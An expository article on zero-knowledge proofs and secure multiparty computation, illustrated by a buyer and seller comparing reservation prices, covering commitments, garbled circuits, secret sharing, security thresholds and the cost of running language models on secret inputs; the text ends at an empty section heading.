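# Zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation for private claims between agents

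## What do zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation promise?

Zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation (MPC) are cryptographic protocols that let parties use secret data without handing it over. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. With MPC, several parties compute a function of their secret inputs and learn only the output. Both ideas date from the 1980s. They matter when independent agents deal with each other. An agent here is any person, firm or AI system that acts for itself or for a principal.

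Suppose prices run from 0 to 100, and a buyer will pay at most 70 for an item that the seller won't sell for less than 50. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price between 50 and 70 suits both, but whoever reveals their limit first risks losing the whole gain of 20 from the trade, because a seller who hears 70 will ask for 70 and a buyer who hears 50 will offer 50.

The obvious solution is an intermediary whom both trust. Each side tells the intermediary its limit, and the intermediary tells them whether a deal exists, perhaps with a price halfway between the limits, which here is 60. This works well if the two sides can find someone honest, discreet and acceptable to both, and if the law lets them share the data at all, but often they can't. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) describes several cases where sharing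 data was a problem. Danish sugar-beet farmers did not want to show bids that reflected their costs to Danisco, the country's only beet processor. In Estonia, nearly 43% of the IT students enrolled over five years had failed to graduate, and the industry's association wondered whether they were leaving for jobs. Finding out required education and tax records that privacy law kept two public bodies from sharing. Boston employers supported a study of pay gaps but had privacy concerns about sharing salary data directly. All three groups turned to MPC, and the Estonian study found no correlation between working during a degree and failing to finish on time.

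Hardware can also substitute for the missing intermediary. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents are meant to stay hidden even from the machine's owner. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which program is running in the enclave.

The cryptographic version of the problem dates to 1982, when Yao, in *Protocols for Secure Computations*, imagined two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without learning anything more about each other's wealth. The buyer and the seller face almost the same question, whether 70 is at least 50. Yao generalised the problem to any number of people who want to compute a function of their private values. One of his applications, "oblivious negotiation", concerns the sale of a house. Each side picks a bargaining strategy from a numbered list, and the two strategies together determine whether the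 house sells and at what price. Both sides learn the outcome, but they learn nothing about each other's strategy beyond what the outcome implies.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Suppose the seller refuses to open talks until the buyer shows that it can pay at least 60. A signed letter from the buyer's bank would prove this, but it would also disclose the whole balance. The buyer needs to prove one predicate (a yes-or-no condition on secret data) without revealing anything else. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) first defined a proof that can do this. The buyer is the prover, the seller is the verifier, and the witness is the secret data that makes the statement true, here the signed letter.

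Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind the kind of proof that a lecturer explains in class, where listeners can interrupt with questions, rather than one written in a book. The verifier asks questions that the prover cannot predict, the prover answers, and the verifier accepts or rejects. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability. Soundness means that if the statement is false, even a cheating prover has only a negligible probability of making the verifier accept. Because some chance of error remains, Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, wrote of "highly convincing (but not absolutely certain) evidence". His description also requires the prover to know a proof. This matters a good deal for agents, because a valid bank signature on any letter exists as a mathematical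 object, and the seller cares whether the buyer holds one.

Simply handing over the bank's letter would be complete and sound, and would reveal everything. So the definition needs a further condition, and "reveals nothing" is awkward to write down, because the verifier may already know a fair amount about the prover. The way out is to compare two situations. In one, the verifier talks to the prover. In the other it talks to nobody and runs an algorithm, the simulator, which receives the statement but not the witness. The proof is zero-knowledge if the simulator produces transcripts that no efficient test can tell from real ones. In symbols, for every efficient test D that outputs 0 or 1,

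|Pr[D(real transcript) = 1] − Pr[D(simulated transcript) = 1]| ≤ μ(n),

where n measures the size of the problem and μ is negligible, meaning that it falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p once n is large enough.

A transcript teaches the verifier nothing about the witness if the verifier could have made it up without help from anyone who knew the witness. The verifier could have worked out from the invented transcript anything it can work out from the real one. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. The reporter has no reason to call if they can generate the same conversations at home on a typewriter, with essentially the same probabilities.

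The simulator has to work for dishonest verifiers too. An example in the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) shows what goes wrong otherwise. A prover claims that y is not a quadratic residue modulo x, meaning that no square leaves the remainder y when divided by x. The verifier secretly flips n coins. For each head it sends the remainder of a random square when divided by x, and for each tail the remainder of a random square times y. The prover has to say whether each number came from a head or a tail. If the claim is true, the two sorts of number differ, and a prover able to tell them apart gets every answer right. If the claim is false, they look exactly alike, and the prover guesses all n coins correctly with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which for 20 coins is less than one in a million.

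An honest verifier learns only that the claim is true, because it flipped the coins itself and could have written the whole transcript alone. But a dishonest verifier can send the number 42 and find out whether 42 is a quadratic residue, which it may be unable to compute quickly on its own. The protocol is therefore sound but may still leak information, so Goldwasser and colleagues replaced it with a zero-knowledge one.

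A simulator can produce a convincing transcript without the witness. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains that this does not let a prover cheat, because only the simulator can rewind the verifier. Typically, the simulator guesses the verifier's next question and prepares an answer to that question only. If the guess is wrong, it returns the verifier to its earlier state and tries again, much as an engineer restores a snapshot of a virtual machine. A prover at the other end of a network gets one attempt. The verifier could also forge a transcript this way, so the transcript is poor evidence for anyone who was not there.

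### Commitments

A proof has to be about a fixed value. Otherwise, a buyer claiming that its limit is at least 60 could pick a suitable number on the spot and prove the claim about that number. A commitment, often compared to a sealed envelope, prevents this with a short string that fixes a value, hides it, and can later be opened only to that value. To commit to 70, the buyer picks a random string r and sends the seller c = Com(70; r). To open the commitment, the buyer sends 70 and r, and the seller recomputes c to check that it matches.

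The scheme is binding if no c can be opened to two different values, and hiding if no efficient test can distinguish commitments to different values. The random string is essential here because there are so few possible values. Without it, the seller could compute the commitment to each of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 and look for a match.

Once the seller holds the commitment c, the buyer can prove in zero knowledge that the committed number is at least 60, without revealing the number. The number may not be the buyer's real limit, because binding only stops the buyer from changing it later.

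### Secure multiparty computation

Whether a deal exists depends on both limits, so neither party can prove it from its own data. The agents need a protocol that imitates the intermediary, and cryptographers took years to agree on what that means. Micali and Rogaway (1991), in *Secure Computation*, were still trying to define this goal nine years after Yao posed the problem. Listing the desirable properties is risky because the list may omit one that some application needs.

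The standard definition instead compares the real protocol with one that uses an imaginary trusted intermediary, called the ideal functionality. This intermediary receives every input in private, computes the agreed function and gives each party its output. It cannot be corrupted and reveals nothing else. A real protocol is secure if no attacker can do more harm in it than some attacker could do with the ideal functionality in place. Proofs of security again use a simulator. Given only the inputs and outputs of the parties that the attacker controls, the simulator must reproduce what the attacker sees in the real protocol, consistently with the honest parties' outputs.

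In the example, suppose the function returns only "deal" or "no deal". A simulator for the buyer receives the buyer's input, 70, and the word "deal", and from these it must produce everything the buyer sees during the protocol. It would receive the same two items whether the seller's limit were 50 or 65, so the messages cannot help the buyer tell these two cases apart.

Privacy in this sense follows directly from the definition, and so does correctness. The ideal functionality always computes the right function, so an attacker cannot make an honest party accept a wrong result. Independence of inputs is less obvious. Evans and colleagues point out that an auction protocol can hide a bid of n dollars and still let a rival turn the hidden bid into one of n + 1. The seller in the example could use a similar trick. If the price is the midpoint of the two limits and the seller submits a copy of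 the buyer's encrypted 70 as its own limit, the price is 70, and the seller takes the whole gain without having read the buyer's number beforehand. An ideal functionality prevents this because each party must choose its input without access to the other's.

This definition has limits because it compares a protocol to a perfect intermediary, and even a perfect intermediary cannot tell whether its inputs are true. Yao already observed that no protocol can stop a party from behaving as if it had a different value, and that a protocol can at most make this the only way to cheat.

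Even with the intermediary, the output can reveal private information. If the intermediary announces the midpoint price of 60, the buyer can double it, subtract its own limit of 70 and get the seller's limit of 50. If it announces only that there is a deal, the buyer learns only that the seller's limit is at most 70, and the seller learns only that the buyer's is at least 50. The choice of function therefore determines much of what stays private, and the agents have to make it before any cryptography starts.

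An intermediary also cannot make anyone take part, and the definition does not address whether agents have an incentive to do so. In many protocols, a party can quit once it has its output and leave the other with nothing. Protocols that prevent this have a property called fairness. Some applications need other guarantees. Evans and colleagues give the example of voting, where voters who can prove to an outsider how they voted are open to coercion. The standard definition does not prevent such proofs.

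### Semi-honest and malicious parties

The value of a secure protocol depends on the misbehaviour it can withstand. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more from what it sees. A malicious party may deviate in any way: it can send malformed messages, swap its input or stop halfway. Lindell calls the semi-honest model very weak, and notes that some natural protocols secure under it break completely if a party merely chooses its random numbers non-randomly. He allows that the model can suffice where the parties essentially trust each other and only want to keep records of their inputs from ending up elsewhere. A buyer and a seller who are strangers lack that trust, so they should want security against malicious parties. Covert security is a compromise in which a cheat may succeed but runs a known risk of detection, and it suits parties with a reputation to lose.

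The number of parties also matters, because many protocols assume an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the parties follow the protocol. With two parties, more than half means both, so the assumption doesn't help a buyer and a seller unless they bring in others. The Danish auction computation used three parties, representing Danisco, the farmers' association and the researchers, partly because three parties could use efficient methods such as secret sharing. Secret sharing splits a value into pieces that reveal it only when enough of them are combined. Adding parties brings back some need for trust, although no single party has to be trusted with the bids.

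### Which tool for which claim

An agent needs a zero-knowledge proof to support a claim about its own private data, while agents that want a result based on several agents' private data need MPC. For example, the buyer can prove to the seller that its committed limit is at least 60, but it cannot prove that its limit is at least the seller's unless the seller discloses a figure, which the seller wants to avoid. A zero-knowledge proof is a special case of joint computation in which only the prover has a secret input and the verifier learns a single bit.

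In practice the two often work together, because MPC against malicious parties has to detect cheating without exposing anyone's input. Yao noted that both sides could expose cheating by revealing all their private computations afterwards, but this would also reveal their values. With zero-knowledge proofs, each party can instead commit to its input at the start and then prove that it computed each message as the protocol prescribes, without revealing that input. Goldwasser and colleagues report that Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed, under a common assumption of complexity theory, that every statement with an efficiently checkable witness has a zero-knowledge proof.

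Goldwasser and colleagues had hoped for this use from the start. If a protocol would be secure with an angel telling one party whether the other was telling the truth, they wanted it to remain secure with a zero-knowledge proof in the angel's place. In 1989 they could show this only in particular instances and otherwise relied on intuition and experience, because there was no general framework yet in which to state the theorem. Later work on how protocols compose supplied that framework.

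## Why is it possible to compute on secrets and to prove without revealing?

The earliest zero-knowledge proofs covered only certain questions in number theory, such as whether a number is a quadratic residue. A buyer with a bank letter needs a method that works for any statement. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gives such a method, built from a zero-knowledge proof for a single problem about graphs.

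### Proving that a graph has a colouring

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines called edges. A three-colouring gives each point one of three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. Finding a three-colouring of a large graph can be very hard, but checking one is easy. Suppose the prover knows a three-colouring of a graph with 100 edges and wants to convince the verifier that one exists without revealing the colouring.

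In each round, the prover shuffles the colours at random, so that red points might become blue, blue points green and green points red. It then commits to the new colour of every point and sends the commitments. The verifier picks an edge at random, the prover opens the commitments for the two points it joins, and the verifier checks that the colours differ. They repeat this with a fresh shuffle and fresh commitments. Goldreich and colleagues also describe a version with locked boxes, in which the prover hands over one box per point and then the keys to two of them.

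If the graph has no three-colouring, any set of colours the prover commits to is wrong on at least one edge. Because commitments are binding, the prover can't change the colours after learning which edge the verifier chose. With 100 edges, the verifier therefore catches a cheating prover with probability at least 1/100 per round, and the prover escapes detection for 2,000 rounds with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, about 2 in a billion. For a graph with m edges, Goldreich and colleagues prescribe m² rounds, here 10,000, which reduces the probability to below e⁻¹⁰⁰.

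The verifier learns nothing about the colouring because each round shows it two different colours in random order, which it could have drawn itself. The prover must reshuffle the colours every round, or the verifier could ask about a new edge each time and soon reconstruct the colouring.

The simulator guesses which edge the verifier will pick, commits to two different random colours at its ends and to 0 everywhere else, and rewinds the verifier whenever the guess is wrong. This takes about 100 attempts per round, or 200,000 for a whole transcript, which is easy for a computer. A dishonest verifier might study the commitments before choosing, to try to avoid the prepared edge, but the commitments hide their contents and give it no useful clue. Cryptographers can build such commitments from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert.

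Rewinding also shows that a successful prover must know a colouring. Anyone able to rewind the prover could ask about all 100 edges for the same set of commitments, and the answers together would form a colouring. So in the bank letter case, the proof gives the seller the evidence it wanted that the buyer actually holds a letter.

### From colourings to any statement

NP is the class of problems in which every true statement has a witness that a computer can check quickly. Three-colouring is NP-complete, so a mechanical procedure can turn any NP statement into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the statement is true. The same procedure turns the witness into a colouring.

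A Boolean circuit can check the claim that the number in the buyer's commitment c is at least 60. It recomputes the commitment from the number and the random string, compares the result with c, and compares the number with 60. To turn the circuit into a graph, each wire becomes a point, and two of the colours stand for true and false. For each gate, a small cluster of extra points rules out every colouring in which the gate's output is wrong. The buyer and seller derive the same graph from the claim, but only the buyer can colour it. The graph is much larger than the original problem, so practical systems encode statements in other ways.

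### Proofs without a conversation

The colouring protocol needs a verifier who stays online for thousands of rounds. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir described how to remove this requirement. The verifier contributes only random choices, so the prover can take those choices from a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string that looks random. The prover prepares the commitments for all rounds at once, hashes them together with the graph, and reads the list of edges off the result. It then publishes the commitments and the openings for those edges. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the openings. The prover can't pick convenient edges, because changing a single commitment changes the whole list.

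However, a cheating prover that uses a hash function can fail in private, change one commitment and hash again, while one facing a live verifier gets only one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2 in a billion, the prover needs about 500 million attempts on average, which a computer can make. The non-interactive version therefore needs more rounds. About 8,800 would lower the probability to 2⁻¹²⁸, which is too small for retrying to be feasible. The usual security argument also treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is, and cryptographers have constructed protocols that are sound with a live verifier but unsound after the Fiat-Shamir step.

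Unlike the transcript of a live conversation, a non-interactive proof convinces anyone who reads it, so the seller could forward the buyer's proof to a rival seller. If the buyer includes the seller's name and the date in the hash, nobody can pass the proof off as part of another negotiation, but the rival still learns that the claim is true.

The colouring proof is also longer than the witness and takes longer to check. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is short and quick to check, however long the computation. The main idea is to encode the computation so that one error shows up almost everywhere. In the graph, a check misses a single bad edge 99 times out of 100. Many SNARKs encode the steps of the computation as polynomials that satisfy a certain equation only if every step is right. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the degree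 is a million and one point is chosen at random from a set of 2²⁵⁶ numbers, a false equation holds at that point with probability at most a million in 2²⁵⁶.

The prover commits to the polynomials with a short string, gets the random point from a hash function, and publishes their values at that point with a short proof that they match the commitment. The "A" in SNARK stands for "argument", which means that soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. A short proof can still leak secret information, so a zero-knowledge SNARK also masks the polynomials with random terms. Some SNARKs need a setup in which someone generates secret numbers and then destroys them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

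### Two parties and a garbled circuit

A proof involves one party's secrets, while a joint computation involves secrets from more than one party. Suppose the buyer and the seller each write down 1 if they would trade at a posted price of 60 and 0 if they would not. They want to compute the AND of the two bits, which is 1 only if both are willing. A party that wrote 0 should learn nothing about the other's bit.

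Yao presented a solution, now known as a garbled circuit, in a 1986 talk. *How to Play any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) contains the first written account. In the form common today, the seller picks two random strings, called labels, for each wire of the AND gate, one for 0 and one for 1. The buyer's wire gets A₀ and A₁, the seller's wire B₀ and B₁, and the output wire C₀ and C₁. The seller then encrypts an output label for each combination of inputs.

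| Buyer's bit | Seller's bit | Keys needed to decrypt | Label inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A₀ and B₀ | C₀ |
| 0 | 1 | A₀ and B₁ | C₀ |
| 1 | 0 | A₁ and B₀ | C₀ |
| 1 | 1 | A₁ and B₁ | C₁ |

The seller shuffles the four encrypted labels and sends them with B₁, the label for its own bit. To the buyer, B₁ is a random string that could stand for either value. If the buyer also has A₁, it can decrypt exactly one of the four labels, C₁. The buyer sends C₁ back, and the seller confirms that it stands for 1.

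The buyer still has to obtain A₁, but asking for it would reveal the buyer's bit. If the seller sent both A₀ and A₁, the buyer could decrypt two entries and see whether they contained the same label, which would expose the seller's bit even to a buyer who had written 0. Oblivious transfer solves this problem. The sender has two messages, the receiver gets one of its choice, and the sender doesn't find out which.

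The protocol in *How to Play any Mental Game* uses a trapdoor permutation, a function f that rearranges a set of numbers. Anyone can compute f, but inverting it requires a secret, the trapdoor. Suppose the sender has two bits, m₀ and m₁, and the receiver wants m₁.

1. The sender chooses f, keeps the trapdoor and sends f to the receiver.
2. The receiver picks two random numbers, x₀ and x₁, and sends the pair x₀ and f(x₁).
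3. The sender inverts both numbers, which gives f⁻¹(x₀) and x₁. From each it derives one bit that nobody can predict without knowing the inverse. It masks m₀ with one of these bits and m₁ with the other, and sends the results.
4. The receiver knows x₁, so it can remove the mask from m₁. It can't invert f on x₀, so m₀ stays hidden.

The sender sees only two random numbers and cannot work out which one the receiver prepared, even with unlimited computing power. The bit the receiver did not choose has weaker protection, because it stays hidden only as long as f is hard to invert. To transfer 128-bit labels, the two sides run the protocol 128 times, with the receiver making the same choice each time.

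Larger circuits work the same way, with the output labels of one gate serving as keys for the next. The buyer works through the circuit without learning any intermediate value. Whole numbers up to 100 fit into seven bits, and a circuit that compares two seven-bit numbers needs seven AND gates. Its other gates compute XOR (whether two bits differ) and need no encrypted table if the labels are chosen suitably. So the buyer and the seller can find out whether 70 is at least 50 with seven garbled gates and seven transfers of labels. The seller has to garble the circuit again for each run, because reusing a garbled circuit with different inputs would give the buyer labels that decrypt more entries.

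### Several parties and shared secrets

Secret sharing suits larger groups, or a buyer and a seller who enlist three servers. All arithmetic here is modulo 1009, so only the remainder after division by 1009 counts. The buyer hides 70 in the line f(x) = 70 + 400x, where 400 is a random slope, and gives f(1) to server 1, f(2) to server 2 and f(3) to server 3. The seller hides 50 in the line g(x) = 50 + 700x.

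| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 70 | 470 | 870 | 261 |
| Shares of 50 | 750 | 441 | 132 |
| Sum of the two shares | 211 | 302 | 393 |
| Product of the two shares | 359 | 250 | 146 |

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. Server 1's share, 470, is consistent with every possible secret, each with a different slope, and all slopes are equally likely. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret. For example, the shares from servers 1 and 2 give 2 × 470 − 870 = 70.

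To add the secrets, each server adds its two shares without communicating with the others. These sums lie on a new line, and 2 × 211 − 302 = 120, which is 70 + 50. Half of that is 60, the midpoint price. Multiplying a shared secret by a public constant is just as easy.

Multiplying two secrets is harder. The product of two lines is a curve of degree two, so determining it takes three shares instead of two. Here the three shares give 3 × 359 − 3 × 250 + 146 = 473, which is the remainder when 70 × 50 = 3,500 is divided by 1009. (A real computation would use a modulus larger than any number that can occur.) If the servers multiplied by a third secret, the degree would rise to three, and three shares would be too few. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, also point out that the curve isn't random, because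 it always factors into the two original lines, so revealing it could disclose more than the product.

The servers therefore have to communicate. In Ben-Or and colleagues' method, they add random curves that are zero at x = 0, then exchange shares again to reduce the degree. In a later, simpler method, each server treats its product share as a new secret and splits it among all three with a fresh random line. Each server then adds the pieces it receives, weighted by 3, −3 and 1. The results are shares of 473 on a random line, ready for the next operation.

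Addition and multiplication are enough for any computation. If a and b are bits, AND is a × b and NOT is 1 − a, so the servers can evaluate any Boolean circuit. The number of communication rounds depends on how many multiplications must be done in sequence, because the servers can do independent ones at the same time.

### Forcing malicious parties to follow the protocol

These constructions work if everyone follows the instructions. A malicious seller could garble a circuit that outputs the buyer's limit instead of "deal" or "no deal". In the oblivious transfer, a malicious receiver could send f(x₀) and f(x₁) and then read both messages.

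Zero-knowledge proofs close these gaps by letting each party prove that its messages follow the protocol for the input it committed to. In *How to Play any Mental Game*, the witness consists of that input and the party's random numbers. Anyone with the witness and the messages the party has received so far could check a new message by recomputing it. The claim is therefore an NP statement, so the colouring protocol can prove it.

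No party may choose its random numbers alone. Otherwise, a receiver in the oblivious transfer could pick some z, compute f(z), and present the result as its random x₀. Everything it sent would follow the protocol, but it would know the inverse of x₀ and could read both of the sender's messages. With two parties, the receiver commits to one random string, the sender then announces another, and the receiver must use the XOR of the two. In the version for larger groups, the parties jointly deal each member random bits that only that member can read.

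With these additions, a malicious party can only behave like a semi-honest one or stop. When more than half of the parties are honest, stopping achieves nothing. At the start, the parties secret-share every input and every string of random bits so that any majority, but no minority, can reconstruct them. If a party quits, the others rebuild its secrets and compute its remaining messages themselves.

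Without an honest majority, this recovery method doesn't work, because a group large enough to reconstruct a quitter's secrets might consist entirely of malicious parties. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, describe a version for this case that tolerates any number of malicious parties but lets them halt the run, although the others can tell who did it. Lindell (2021), in *Secure Multiparty Computation*, calls this protection "security with abort". The malicious parties may get the result while the honest parties get nothing, and a two-party protocol cannot always prevent this.

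### How many cheats can a protocol withstand?

Both versions assume that trapdoor permutations exist, and therefore that no attacker has the computing power to invert them. In 1988, Ben-Or and colleagues showed that parties with private channels between them don't need any such assumption. *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols*, by Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård, reached almost the same result that year by different means, allowing a tiny probability of error. Attackers with unlimited computing power still learn nothing if they are semi-honest and make up fewer than half of the parties, or malicious and make up fewer than a third.

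| Result | Assumptions | Attackers tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Goldreich and colleagues (1987) | Trapdoor permutations | Any number if semi-honest, fewer than half if malicious |
| Goldreich and colleagues, version with abort | Trapdoor permutations | Any number if malicious, but they can halt the run |
| Ben-Or and colleagues (1988) | Private channels | Fewer than half if semi-honest, fewer than a third if malicious |
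| Chaum and colleagues (1988) | Private channels | Fewer than a third if malicious |
| Rabin and Ben-Or (1989) | Private channels and broadcast | Fewer than half if malicious |

The limit of one half for semi-honest parties already appears when two parties compute an AND. Let a be the buyer's bit, b the seller's bit and T a transcript of their messages. Each message depends only on the sender's bit, its random numbers and the earlier messages, so the probability of T is a product of one factor that depends on a and another that depends on b. It follows that

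Pr[T | a=1, b=1] × Pr[T | a=0, b=0] = Pr[T | a=1, b=0] × Pr[T | a=0, b=1].

A seller with b = 0 must not learn a, so T must be equally likely for (0, 0) and (1, 0). Likewise, a buyer with a = 0 must not learn b, so T must be equally likely for (0, 0) and (0, 1). The equation then implies that T is equally likely for (1, 1) as well. A willing buyer would see the same messages whether or not the seller was willing, so the buyer could never find out whether they had a deal. Garbled circuits avoid this problem only because the parties lack the computing power to extract the information in the messages. Ben-Or and colleagues extend the two-party argument to larger groups by splitting each group into two halves.

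One reason for the one-third limit on malicious parties is that they can report false shares. Suppose server 3 reports 221 when its real share of 70 is 261. Servers 1 and 2 together still give 70, but servers 1 and 3 give 90, and the numbers don't show whether server 2 or server 3 is lying. A fourth server would hold the share 661. The three honest points would then lie on one line, and no other line would pass through three of the points, so the false share could be identified. Chaum and colleagues give another reason for the limit. Without a broadcast channel, a cheat can send different messages to different parties, so the honest parties need a two-thirds majority to agree on what someone said.

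Rabin and Ben-Or (1989), in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority*, raised the limit to one half by assuming a broadcast channel, on which everyone receives the same message. Their shares carry authentication data, which lets the other parties recognise a forged share with high probability. With three servers, this would expose server 3's forged share, 221, and the two good shares would be enough to recover 70. A small chance of error remains. As Escudero and Fehr note in *On Fully-Secure Honest Majority MPC without n² Round Overhead*, security is perfect only below one third and statistical between one third and one half.

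*Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority* later showed that a subprotocol of the 1989 construction is insecure against an attacker who chooses which parties to corrupt while the protocol is running. The paper also gave secure and more efficient replacements, so the threshold of one half still holds.

A buyer and a seller who compute without outside help have to rely on a computational assumption, and either of them can halt the protocol. They can avoid both problems by bringing in three servers, at least two of which are honest.

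## What does it cost in time and communication?

A buyer and a seller can compare their limits privately in a fraction of a second. Larger computations take more time and communication, and this is still the main obstacle for large language models. Parties in MPC send each other a lot of data or wait for each other's messages, whereas a zero-knowledge prover works alone but does far more arithmetic than the original computation required.

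### Comparing two prices

Real prices need more than seven bits. A 32-bit number can represent amounts up to about 43 million euros in cents, and comparing two such numbers takes a circuit with 32 AND gates. The garbled AND gate described earlier contains four encrypted labels of 16 bytes each. The half-gates method, which Zahur, Rosulek and Evans published in 2015, splits each AND gate into two simpler gates, each with one input known to one of the parties. This reduces the four encrypted labels to two, or 32 bytes, so the garbled circuit takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 bytes.

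The seller also sends 32 labels for its own input, which take another 512 bytes. The buyer gets its labels through 32 oblivious transfers. In a common version based on elliptic curves, each transfer takes a 32-byte message from the buyer and two encrypted labels from the seller, which adds about 2 KB. The total is roughly 3.5 KB, which takes 0.3 milliseconds to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second.

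The buyer and seller spend most of the time waiting for messages to arrive. The seller starts the oblivious transfers, the buyer answers, the seller sends the encrypted labels with the garbled circuit, and the buyer returns the result. If a message takes 40 milliseconds to cross an ocean, these four messages take 160 milliseconds. A larger circuit requires sending more bytes but no more messages.

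### Rounds and network delay

Secret sharing sends less data than garbled circuits but needs more rounds of communication. In the best protocols for three semi-honest servers, each server sends one bit per AND gate, while a garbled circuit needs 256 bits. In 2016, Toshinori Araki and colleagues reported that three servers on a fast local network computed over 7 billion AND gates per second this way. But every multiplication that depends on an earlier one requires another round of messages.

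The 32-gate comparison circuit compares the numbers bit by bit, and each gate needs the output of the one before, so it takes 32 rounds. These take about 3 milliseconds in a data centre with a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, and 1.3 seconds across an ocean with a delay of 40 milliseconds. A different circuit compares all the bit positions at once, then combines the results in pairs. It needs about 90 AND gates instead of 32, but only six rounds, which take 0.24 seconds across the ocean. Designers of secret-sharing protocols often use more gates to reduce the number of rounds.

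The same calculation shows why auctions are practical. The servers can find the highest of 1,000 sealed bids with a ten-level knockout tournament. Each match takes a comparison and another 32 AND gates to carry the winning bid forward, so a level takes seven rounds. The whole tournament takes 70 rounds and about 122,000 AND gates, or 15 KB of traffic per server. At 40 milliseconds per round, the servers wait 2.8 seconds.

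Parties can also do much of the work before they know their inputs. Donald Beaver showed in 1991 how to prepare a multiplication in advance. The parties start with shares of two random numbers and of their product, for example a = 12, b = 30 and c = 360. To multiply 70 by 50, they reveal the differences 70 − 12 = 58 and 50 − 30 = 20. These disclose nothing, because a and b are random and stay secret. The product is then

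70 × 50 = c + 58b + 20a + 58 × 20 = 360 + 1,740 + 240 + 1,160 = 3,500.

The right-hand side contains only shared values multiplied by public numbers, so each party can compute its share of the result alone. The negotiation itself requires very little work, but the parties need a fresh triple for every multiplication, and two parties without a helper must produce the triples with oblivious transfer or computationally heavy encryption.

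### The price of malicious security

A semi-honest protocol gives no protection against a seller who garbles the wrong circuit. In one remedy, called cut-and-choose, the seller garbles many copies of the circuit and reveals everything about a random subset chosen by the buyer. The buyer evaluates the rest only if the revealed copies are correct. With a suitable way of combining the results, 40 copies keep a cheating seller's chance of success to about one in a trillion. Comparing two prices then takes about 40 KB of garbled circuits instead of 1 KB, which hardly matters, but a 40-fold increase would be a problem for a circuit with a billion gates. Newer methods authenticate the gates of a single circuit and avoid most of this repetition.

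Protocols based on secret sharing can attach a tag to every shared value, equal to the value multiplied by a secret key that no party knows. A party that alters its share must also alter the tag to match, which requires guessing the key. The tags roughly double the data that the parties hold and process once the computation starts. Producing tagged triples in advance takes much more time and communication, at least when there is no honest majority.

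### Running a language model on secret inputs

A language model with 7 billion parameters does about 7 billion multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A simple circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has about 120 AND gates, so garbling the multiplications alone would produce about 27 terabytes of data per token. Sending that data over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take six hours.

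Secret sharing does far better because most of a model's computation is matrix products. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, and the three servers can multiply their shares and add up the results before exchanging anything. A sum of 4,096 products therefore takes only as much communication as a single multiplication. In a typical 7-billion-parameter model, the matrix products for one token have about 1.4 million entries. With 8-byte numbers and the resharing method described earlier, the servers would send each other about 65 megabytes in all.

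The operations between the matrix products are harder. They include exponentials, divisions and square roots, which the servers have to build from many comparisons and multiplications in sequence. If each of 32 layers took 100 rounds, one token would need 3,200 rounds. These would take a third of a second in a data centre but more than two minutes with a delay of 40 milliseconds per round. The model can't start on the next token until it has the current one, so the delays add up over the whole reply. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) also attributes a large part of the overhead of MPC to communication between the parties.

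Published measurements are well above these idealised figures. In *PUMA* (2023), Ye Dong and colleagues reported about five minutes per token for the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B on three servers. In *BumbleBee* (2025), Wen-jie Lu and colleagues reported about 14 minutes per token for the same model with only two parties. Both systems ran on ordinary processors and assume semi-honest parties. At those speeds, a 100-token reply takes about 8 hours with PUMA and 23 with BumbleBee, so two agents could use a jointly computed model for a one-word answer but not for a conversation.

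### Why proving is slower than computing

A prover doesn't have to wait for a network, and it may know all the data. Proving a claim about a single number takes milliseconds. Large computations are slow to prove, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) traces to four sources.

The arithmetic is one reason proofs are slow. Graphics processors (GPUs) multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers very quickly, but a proof works with remainders modulo a large prime. In systems based on elliptic curves, these numbers have about 256 bits, and each multiplication takes many machine operations. Newer systems use primes of 31 to 64 bits, which makes them faster, but they need extra care because different results can leave the same remainder. With the modulus 1009 from the earlier example, a prover could pass off 473 as 70 × 50. The prover therefore has to show that no intermediate result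 exceeds the modulus.

Proving also takes memory because the prover must account for every intermediate value, which an ordinary computation discards as it goes. Xia and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which proves steps of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. For one step on a 7-billion-parameter model, it allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on an 80 GB card only by handling one layer at a time.

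The prover must then commit to this record, which means encoding and hashing all of it or running it through elliptic-curve operations. In a study that Xia and colleagues cite, committing and proving took 463 seconds on a server processor for one polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients, about 1.1 GB of data. Finally, if the data doesn't fit in the GPU's memory, the prover has to move it in and out or recompute it.

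### Sumcheck for matrix products

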